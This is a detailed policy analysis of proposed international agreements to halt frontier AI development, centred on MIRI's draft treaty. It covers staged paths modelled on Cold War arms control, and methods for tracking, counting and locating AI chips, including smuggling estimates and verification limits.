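Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as a province and would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement modelled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA, but the agency inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare itself bound by the AI treaty's principles and accept inspections without joining the treaty.

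The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without settling its status, and Beijing has tolerated this for decades. But Taiwan's reactors never mattered to the rest of the world as TSMC's factories do. The technical body would have to share its findings on those factories with Beijing as well as Washington. Sales of chipmaking machines would need consensus on the Council, so China could veto TSMC's purchases from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines. Taiwan would have no vote on any of this. Its government might reasonably fear that the factories would protect it less once its main adversary had a say in their future, and the draft offers it nothing in return beyond continued access to the market.

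### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They answer that people could keep using today's models, and that society does not accept anything near a 10% chance of extinction from other technologies. Nuclear power regulators require precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

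The strength of this answer depends on the 10% figure, which comes from surveys and expert guesses, whereas the risk figures for a reactor come largely from engineering data. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a halt would mean 600,000 more deaths a year. At that rate, the deaths from a halt would exceed the expected deaths from a 0.1% risk after about 13 years, but would take about 1,300 years to exceed those from a 10% risk. This rough calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that a halt removes the danger completely. Still, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is not reckless to refuse a ban that might last for decades.

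The restrictions on science are narrower than they may seem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ around 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They regret the need for a ban and hope it will do little damage outside AI. That hope is hard to reconcile with the ban on advances in AI chip manufacturing, because the same factory processes also produce smartphone chips.

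In the United States, the restrictions would also raise free-speech problems under the Constitution. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a law is constitutional.

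Governments could also abuse the treaty's powers to track researchers, concentrate computing power in a few places and monitor its use, all of which would suit a police state. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

This reply is weaker coming from them, because they think developers are unlikely to make a superintelligence that obeys anyone. In their view, the race would usually end with no human in power. The danger of dictatorship under the treaty therefore has to be weighed mostly against the danger of extinction, and the argument depends on how likely extinction is. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. These might work in California, but it is harder to see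 who would enforce them in a one-party state. When the draft came out, the team promised a further post on authoritarianism, but MIRI's list of its posts up to September 2026 does not include one.

### Shorter or milder limits

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI looks more threatening, one of the gentler approaches a government might prefer even if it accepts that the danger is real. They object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that a ban on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control how people used the model, which is more intrusive and much harder to verify. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but by November they were reporting anecdotes from AI companies of models that significantly sped up research. Their treaty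 would let people keep using old models, which looks riskier with each generation that arrives before an agreement.

A treaty could instead cap training runs at today's level of computing and leave research unrestricted. Epoch AI finds that the computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective computing grows 15-fold. Under a cap, only the threefold improvement would remain, and progress, measured in doublings of effective computing, would continue at about two fifths of its present pace. If methods improve tenfold a year, it would continue at about three fifths. The cap would also be easier to enforce, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. It would slow progress but not stop it, so it would appeal to people who think a few extra years would be enough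 to make AI safe.

Scher and colleagues doubt that a pause of a few years would be long enough. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think that making a superintelligence safe could take much longer, and that governments would also want years to deal with unemployment and concentrated power. Some developers hope to have AI do the safety research quickly during a short pause. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems capable of solving it might already be too dangerous to trust. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades and end early if the work goes well.

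The halt would be difficult to end under the current text. The agreement has no expiry date, and its articles set no test for lifting the limits. The commentary suggests some conditions, such as several years of success in safety research, but a change would need the consent of both Council members, so either could keep the halt in place by refusing. A member that disagreed could leave only by giving up its chips. New START ran for ten years, with an option to extend it by up to five. A similar term would make the treaty easier to sign, because the limits would lapse unless both powers still wanted them. But it would also give each power a date to prepare for, and perhaps a reason to start preparing in secret.

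## The staged path to an agreement

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their draft treaty immediately. An appendix describes six stages that could lead to it, starting with modest steps by the United States and China and ending with the safe construction of superintelligence. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They argue that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that governments could take the easier steps now, while the political will for a full treaty is missing. They give no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next, so the conditions below are inferences from what each stage would need.

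### Stage one: a declaration and groundwork

The first step would be a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese presidents each promise not to use AI for certain purposes. Scher and colleagues leave the list of purposes open. The easiest uses to ban are those neither government wants anyway, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the two countries' presidents ruled out in Lima in 2024. The wider promise on military decisions that Bessent reported in November 2026 still has no published text.

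The declaration would also include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. This is modeled on the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which China has made since 1964 and the United States has always declined to make. Under the cyberattack pledge, both countries could keep their hacking tools and use them to retaliate.

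The pledge's wording would cause trouble because AI already writes so much code that almost any serious cyberattack may soon count as AI-driven. The pledge would then cover cyberattacks on infrastructure in general. In 2015 both governments endorsed a voluntary UN norm against damaging infrastructure, but it did not settle the matter. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied it. A no-first-use pledge would not forbid such preparation, since hidden access is not yet an attack. A ban on preparation would be more useful, but neither country could check compliance without looking inside the other's hacking units.

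The rest of stage one is less public. The two governments, perhaps with others, would monitor AI developments, share what they learn and publish some of it to draw attention to new risks. Each would also begin tracking AI chips and research, and declare some of the results. A government can start counting its own chips without a foreign partner, and any later limit would require that count. In a separate list of steps governments could take today, Scher and colleagues suggest sharing the locations of large data centres, avoiding secret ones, and working with China on standards for testing whether open-weight models could help someone make a biological weapon.

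Research on verification would also begin in this stage, although *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes it as already under way. The paper compares it to Project Vela, the Pentagon programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the first test ban. AI developers want something similar. In July 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories from frontier companies. In August it recommended that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Of everything in stage one, this work has the strongest case for starting first,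 because it will probably take the longest and does not depend on trust.

Finally, interested governments would hold first conversations about a coalition and put money into safety research.

### What the later stages add

Stage two would make the exchange of information regular and partly secret. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials would get secure channels. Once a year, each country would tell the other the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of its most consequential AI systems. Neither would have to share model weights or algorithms. Each country would also give notice before a training run or deployment above an agreed size. Other countries could then make similar disclosures on the same forms.

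Advance notice of large training runs would require each government to know what its own companies are training and to believe that its disclosures would stay secret. There is a good precedent in a 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they test long-range missiles. However, notice of a missile test mainly prevents a false alarm, while a rival given notice of a huge training run also learns that it may be about to fall behind. The rival might respond by spying on the run or starting a larger one. A short notice giving only the date, place and approximate size would reduce that temptation but not remove it.

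In stage three the two governments would negotiate the ban on large training runs, the registration of chips and the restrictions on research. They would also rehearse the inspections before anyone depended on them. The technical condition is that inspectors can check how chips are used without learning the owner's secrets. The political condition is harder, because each government would have to accept that its own developers are part of the danger, along with criminals and the other country. Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails in September, when he agreed to the incident channel, because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

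The treaty would take effect in stage four, which would require ratification, trained inspectors and a reasonably complete register of chips. In stage five, with the halt in place, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe, and governments would prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. In stage six, the world would build superintelligence using the solutions found in stage five.

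Someone would have to decide when stage five was over. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. A council of experts could decide, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more cautious. A formal test would be clearer, but companies would put great effort into passing it whether or not their systems were safe. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for going further. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, but governments would have to accept a halt without knowing what would end it.

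Finke would also let a country leave with four months' notice instead of the twelve in the MIRI draft. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could respond before an outsider caught up. But the shorter notice would give the remaining members less time to react if a country left in order to race.

### What existed by December 2026

| Stage | Step | Counterpart |
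|---|---|---|
| One | Declaration on banned uses | Partial: a joint statement on nuclear weapons, and a wider military promise with no published text |
| One | No first use of AI cyberattacks on infrastructure | None known |
| One | Sharing information | Agreed in September, with no confirmed session since |
| One | Tracking and declaring chips and research | Not in the September agreement, though private groups publish estimates |
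| One | Research on verification | Under way, but no joint American and Chinese project announced |
| One | Coalition building | Several competing groups, including WAICO and the G7 |
| Two | Secure channel | Agreed in September, with no public operating rules |
| Two | Confidential yearly disclosures | Not in the September agreement |
| Two | Notice of large training runs | Not in the September agreement |
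| Two | Wider declarations and voluntary commitments | The Bletchley Declaration, and safety commitments by companies including China's Zhipu AI in 2024 |
| Three | Negotiated limits and joint tests of verification | None known |
| Four to six | A treaty, and what follows it | None |

The two governments have not followed the order in the appendix. They agreed on a channel, which belongs to stage two, without first agreeing on cyberattacks or declaring any chips. This did no obvious harm, since a channel depends on neither. Stage three depends much more on the earlier steps, because a limit on training would mean little if nobody knew where the chips were or how to check them.

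American officials have said little about where the steps might lead. Bessent came closest in November, when he said that progress in AI would increase "the need to engage in new areas of risk management", but he did not mention limits.

### How long the Cold War sequence took

The United States and the Soviet Union also began with communication and reached inspections much later. The last column shows when each step would happen if the same intervals followed the September 2026 agreement on an incident channel.

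| Step | Date | Time since the previous step | Same pace from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test | 2026 |
| Ban on all but underground nuclear tests | August 1963 | Under 2 months | 2026 |
| First limits on long-range missiles | May 1972 | Almost 9 years | 2035 |
| On-site inspection of missile bases | December 1987 | Over 15 years | 2051 |

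Slowly growing trust does not explain these intervals. The hotline and the test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The hotline did not produce the ban, since diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The ban left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections to check them. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

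By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which made it possible to agree on limits. They limited missile launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could not count warheads. Inspectors entered missile bases only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. By then the two countries had some practice with inspections, because in 1986 they and 33 other states had agreed to inspections of one another's military exercises.

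So governments limited what they could already see, and extended the limits when technology or politics let them see more. For AI, this suggests starting with the largest data centres, which satellites can find, before trying to control small clusters or research. Waiting had a serious drawback, however, because the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the two countries were taking these steps.

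### Two ways to build a coalition

The first conversations with other governments in stage one would have to make clear what the coalition is for. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the usual comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is misleading. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology from spreading beyond those who already have it. Applied to AI, it would keep chips and powerful models away from terrorists and reckless states, while the United States and China went on developing both. The MIRI agreement would stop everyone, including those two countries.

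MIRI prefers to compare a halt to a defensive alliance against a common enemy. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and Britain and the United States joined the Soviet Union against Germany. In China, the Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Governments in such alliances put up with hated partners and enormous costs. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war effort. The comparison also explains why a halt might end, because alliances dissolve once the threat has gone.

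MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear threat than an invading army and is not external in the same way. The second difference seems more serious to me.

American and Chinese companies stand to gain from more capable AI, whereas nobody in Britain stood to gain from the German army's success. Most of the alliances on MIRI's list also formed after the fighting had begun, and wartime allies kept racing for decisive weapons. For example, the United States and Britain built the atomic bomb together and hid the project from the Soviet Union, their ally.

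The two framings suit different stages. Washington and Beijing already agree that criminals and terrorists should not have dangerous models, and that is enough for most of stages one and two. Stage three requires both governments to see unrestrained development itself as a threat. Members who joined a coalition to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists may not share that view.

### Starting without Washington or Beijing

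Middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developers to match the American and Chinese ones, could try to start by themselves. Under one plan, France, Britain, the European Union or any other willing governments would form a coalition that others could join. They would announce in advance which AI developments they would treat as intolerable, hoping to change opinion in the United States and China before a crisis.

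Middle powers' leverage comes mostly from the supply chain and their markets. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch. South Korean companies make most of the memory used in AI chips, which MIRI identifies as another bottleneck in production. Middle powers could also refuse to import AI from countries without certification, as Ho and colleagues suggested, and a European refusal could be costly for American companies. But the Dutch and South Korean governments depend on the United States for their defence, and would risk a great deal by withholding machines or memory from the American chip industry.

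The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what such a coalition can achieve. Canada called for it in 1996, and 122 countries signed it about a year later. It reduced the use and trade of mines well beyond its membership, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined, and five European countries near Russia have since left. A landmine treaty protects people in the countries that sign it, but an AI halt that covered only middle powers would leave almost all frontier development untouched. Their coalition would therefore be useful mainly for preparing inspections, standards and a treaty text that the two leading countries could adopt later.

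Membership is another difficulty. The Toda Peace Institute criticises Amodei's plan to begin with democracies, arguing that democracies weaken their standing as rule-makers when they write rules that others cannot help create. It instead proposes a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI. That would include everyone, but would probably be slower than a small group.

### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

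*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, which would take effect at once but pause development only if a model looked too dangerous. The countries' AI safety institutes would set a training threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to stop the work. Ideally the rules would cover military models too, and the treaty would have to include the United States and China.

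This design could attract governments that disagree about the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% would expect the pause never to happen, so it would give up little by signing. One that puts the risk at 10% would get a way to pause that it expects to need. Under the MIRI draft, the less worried government would have to accept a halt it considers pointless.

It is hard to agree that the sign has appeared. The US nuclear regulator aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot certify a model as safe, and that a worrying result may not prove it dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. They cite a suggestion to design tests that would convince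 politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether novices get further with a model's help.

The model that triggers the pause may be the most valuable one anybody has built, so its developer and government would have the strongest reason to dispute the result just when they had to obey it. An institute might also be able to examine only models from its own country, so Beijing would have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American company. A pause would be credible only if inspectors could check it from the first day, so a conditional treaty still needs the chip tracking and verification research of the early stages, although it could postpone the argument about limits.

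### One comprehensive bargain

Other campaigners would go straight to a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It would apply from 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, and members would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 to make a treaty their main goal. The first summit produced the Bletchley Declaration rather than a treaty.

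A single bargain lets negotiators trade a concession on chips for one on inspections, and no country has to restrain itself while waiting for the others to take the next step. It can also be fast. The American secretary of state opened the Washington naval conference in November 1921 by naming the ships that each power should scrap, and twelve weeks later five countries signed the treaty without having a hotline or inspectors.

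But battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so signatories could rely on ordinary observation. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. It banned a whole class of weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a large secret programme. AI training is easier to hide than a battleship, though the largest training runs are probably harder to hide than a biological laboratory. A comprehensive AI treaty signed before verification was ready would depend heavily on good faith.

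A framework convention is a compromise in which governments first agree on aims and institutions, then add specific duties in later agreements called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report advice that governments name the protocols at the start and set a timetable for negotiating them, so that the convention does not stay vague.

### Whether easy steps delay the hard ones

The main objection to the staged path is that governments may spend the available time on steps that demand little of them. At the Cold War pace, limits on training would arrive in 2035, but forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. The draft treaty assumes that the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. Even at that rate, by 2035 16 H100 chips could take under an hour to train a model equal to one that needs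 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the draft's limits would be almost useless. Scher and colleagues also think that large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but might appear as governments recognised what was at stake.

An easy step can also take the place of a harder one. After the 1963 test ban, radioactive fallout declined and so did public pressure, but the two superpowers then tested more bombs underground than they had tested before the treaty. An AI hotline could have a similar effect if it let both presidents say they had dealt with the danger.

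Defenders of the staged path reply that no hard step has come without easier ones before it. The naval treaty of 1922 is a counterexample, but the claim holds up better for agreements that let hostile nuclear powers inspect each other. In 1974, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, two years after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites that experiment as a model for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related argument that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

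The objection therefore applies to some early steps much more than others. Chip counts and trial inspections shorten the path to a limit, and governments can begin them before they agree on anything else. A declaration on banned uses does little to prepare for a limit. Preparation would also help if a disaster suddenly changed the politics, as the Cuban missile crisis did, because leaders could then skip stages that would otherwise take years. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty from the September talks, but it urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development without first settling easier subjects.

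Governments can also use one agreement to commit themselves to negotiating the next. The 1963 test ban committed its parties to keep negotiating toward an end to all nuclear tests, but it set no deadline, and they did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996. In 1985, governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer and called for a protocol on the chemicals that damage it, if possible by 1987. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, helped by the discovery of the ozone hole. The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 set a date for another conversation but do not say when negotiations on a limit would begin.

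## Counting and locating AI chips

Compute tracking means recording how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: following new chips from the factory, finding undeclared existing chips, and preventing misuse of chips inspectors know about. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention had gone to preventing misuse. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as smaller amounts of compute come to matter.

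### The records a chip leaves

TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, for most leading AI chips in Taiwan. It prints several dozen on each 30-centimetre silicon wafer. TSMC knows how many wafers it started and what share of the dies worked, so it can calculate the maximum number of chips that could be made from them.

Packaging then joins the logic dies to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the dies data. TSMC does most of this for leading AI chips too, but the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so eight million stacks are enough for at most a million Blackwells. The memory makers' records therefore provide a second count that doesn't depend on TSMC's. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a comparison of this kind, which assigns parts to the quarter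 when manufacturers used them rather than the quarter when the finished chips were sold.

| Step | Record | Who keeps it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started, share of working dies | Chip factory | Dies written off as scrap |
| Packaging | Packages completed, memory stacks used | Packaging plant, memory makers | Stockpiled parts |
| Sale | Invoices, serial numbers | Chip designer | Resale to later owners |
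| Shipping | Customs declarations | Exporting and importing countries | False labels or destinations |
| Installation | Site inventory, building permits | Data centre operator, local government | Chips still in warehouses |
| Power use | Meter readings | Electricity company | Sites with their own generators |

Chips are hardest to trace after they are sold. Nvidia often delivers to a company that assembles servers, and records the revenue at that point, so its accounts may not identify the final owner. Installation also takes about three months, so Epoch AI assumes that only 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other four million would have been in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings, and a register would have to cover them.

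If inspectors know which model of chip a site uses, they can work out the maximum number it is running from an electricity meter reading. Ten thousand H100s and their servers need about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as much power for the same computing capacity.

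### How many there are, and whose

The 20 million figure is already out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the world total has probably passed 40 million. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply about 44 million in July, though they include some sites still under construction.

Concentrated ownership makes AI chips easier to count. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies, so a register of owners would list companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for the chips that OpenAI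 and Anthropic use.

About 10% of the compute added since 2022 is located in China, according to the customs-based estimate cited earlier. By number of chips, the share is about 18%, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips, partly because of American export controls. A register that recorded only the number of chips would therefore overstate China's capacity and understate America's.

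All these figures are estimates. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. That is precise enough for studying the industry but much too imprecise for checking a treaty, so inspectors would need the manufacturers' own records.

### Checking the register against production

For the basic check, inspectors would take the number of chips ever made, subtract those certified as destroyed and those declared by their owners, and ask about the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten tried a rough version with public data on 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named companies. They thought further work would identify most of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents is about 12 times the capacity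 of Huawei's Inner Mongolian site.

Better books would shrink the remainder but not eliminate it. Suppose chipmakers have produced 45 million H100-equivalents and inspectors know that total to within 1%. A state could then hide 450,000 without making the totals look wrong. At the speed assumed in the first section, 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that many chips could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in

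5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (450,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about a month.

A count with an error of 0.1% could miss 45,000 chips, which would need about ten and a half months. Ruling out a single extra group of 16 chips, the size at which the MIRI draft requires declaration, would take a count accurate to one part in 2.8 million. As the stock grows, the same percentage error also amounts to more chips.

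Serial numbers would allow a much stronger test. Inspectors could pick chips at random from the factories' lists and ask to see each one. If 1% were missing, a sample of 230 would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic for containers. If all 45 million chips are treated as H100s, inspectors would need to pick about 10,400 to have the same chance of detecting a hidden cluster of 10,000, and about a million to detect a cluster of 100.

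However, a missing chip may just be broken, lost or badly recorded. If 1% of old chips had been scrapped without paperwork, those chips would outnumber a hidden cluster of 10,000 by 45 to one. Serial numbers would therefore work best for chips made after an agreement began. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips, which would give owners a reason to hand them over for certified destruction. They also suggest letting foreign inspectors check only samples of the sales records, so companies would not have to show a rival country their whole customer list.

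### What smuggling shows

Smuggled chips appear in the manufacturer's records, but no accurate record shows where they ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up public allegations about chips sent illegally to China and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then estimated the total in two ways. The first estimate, 530,000, started from the alleged cases, allowed for false or exaggerated ones, and assumed that police and reporters had found about a quarter of the traffic. The second, 700,000, multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each sold. Combining the two produced the middle figure of 660,000 and the wide range given in the first section.

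The two results are fairly close, but each depends on a guess about undetected smuggling. The assumed detection rate alone ranges from 10% to 80%. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

One alleged smuggling case closely resembles a register check. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference of about 50,000 was found only because someone compared imports with the equipment on site. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

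Customs records can reveal a similar mismatch. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, though rarely by a factor of six. Neither record shows which servers made up the difference or where they are now.

Smuggling would also complicate the start of an agreement. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so Beijing could probably find many of them by asking the dealers, some of whom have handled orders of 200 or 300 chips. But declaring them would mean admitting to Washington that Chinese companies hold chips that American law was supposed to keep from them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, and American officials might dislike rewarding the buyers. Without an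 amnesty, the register would initially omit several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

### How small a site inspectors could find

Tracking new chips does not help inspectors find chips that someone has already hidden. They would have to find the building that houses the chips, which gets much harder as the building gets smaller. The table uses the same chip speed as above, and most of the outward signs it lists come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

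| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large power lines, substations, extensive cooling | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
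| 100 | About 100 kW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |

A search can start with satellite images, which can be taken without permission from the country below. A 10,000-chip facility fits in about 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower could help identify it, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They warn that this is a single study. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a government trying to hide a site may defeat the method. Thermal images can detect the waste heat from a large site, but factories and bitcoin mines also give off a lot of heat.

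Public sources already reveal much about the largest sites. According to Liang, Epoch AI's list covered more than 60 of them in July 2026, with about 27% of the world's AI compute. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44%. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. It combines satellite images, which showed villages demolished to make way for data centres, with company documents describing servers built for large AI models. Huawei was not hiding the campus, so the case is weak evidence that public sources could reveal secret ones.

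Electricity data can help confirm that a suspected site is an AI data centre. AI data centres often draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock, and the United States has at least 137 large bitcoin mines. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. An operator that generates its own power would not appear in the electricity company's records, and a foreign government would need the host country's help to see those records.

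Finding data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends more on people and paperwork. A data centre needs engineers, cooling technicians, suppliers and guards, any of whom might reveal it. Governments can interview them, protect whistleblowers, and infiltrate domestic smuggling networks. Intercepted internet traffic is of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Vibration and noise sensors have to be placed nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected underground site but are little use for searching a country. Inspectors who get inside can identify a data centre quickly because rows of server racks are easy to recognise.

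Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor the largest clusters first. Governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining groups of more than 16 would take about two years. Most of the world's compute is in a few large facilities, so the early steps would cover most of it even if thousands of small clusters remained unmonitored.

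That schedule looks achievable for a government that wants to find chips on its own territory. It can demand sales records, offer compensation and send police. Finding chips that another government is hiding is harder, because that government controls the police, the electricity meters and the airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

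How much a hidden cluster matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training. The proposals surveyed would ban training above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in three days, but it would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷, by which time its chips would be badly out of date. Satellites and supply records might therefore be enough to police a cap near today's frontier, but policing a much lower cap would depend heavily on informants and inspections.

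### Asking a chip where it is

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A chip in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor would normally reply in well under 10 milliseconds.

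Timing a chip's replies can show that it is near a server, but not that it is far away. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network, so the operator needs servers close to every place where chips are supposed to be. Timing also can't distinguish places very near each other. Hong Kong is roughly 30 kilometres from central Shenzhen, which changes the reply time by well under a millisecond. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could answer from another machine, and a chip without an outside connection could not answer at all.

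Scher and colleagues see location reporting through firmware, the software built into a chip's hardware, as a supplement to other methods. When they wrote in 2025, existing chips did not have it, and owners could refuse the update that would add it. Governments could bundle that update with security patches that owners want. This might catch smugglers and small companies, but Scher and colleagues do not think current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. Location reporting is most useful for chips already on a register. If 5,000 chips sold to a Malaysian company stopped replying in the same week, inspectors would know which building to visit.

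In the United States, adding location features to AI chips has support from both parties. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such features for advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them on exported chips within six months of becoming law and make exporters tell the Commerce Department if they learned a chip had been diverted. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software, which customers could choose to install, that could estimate a chip's location partly from signal delay. As of early December 2026, location reporting still appeared to be voluntary.

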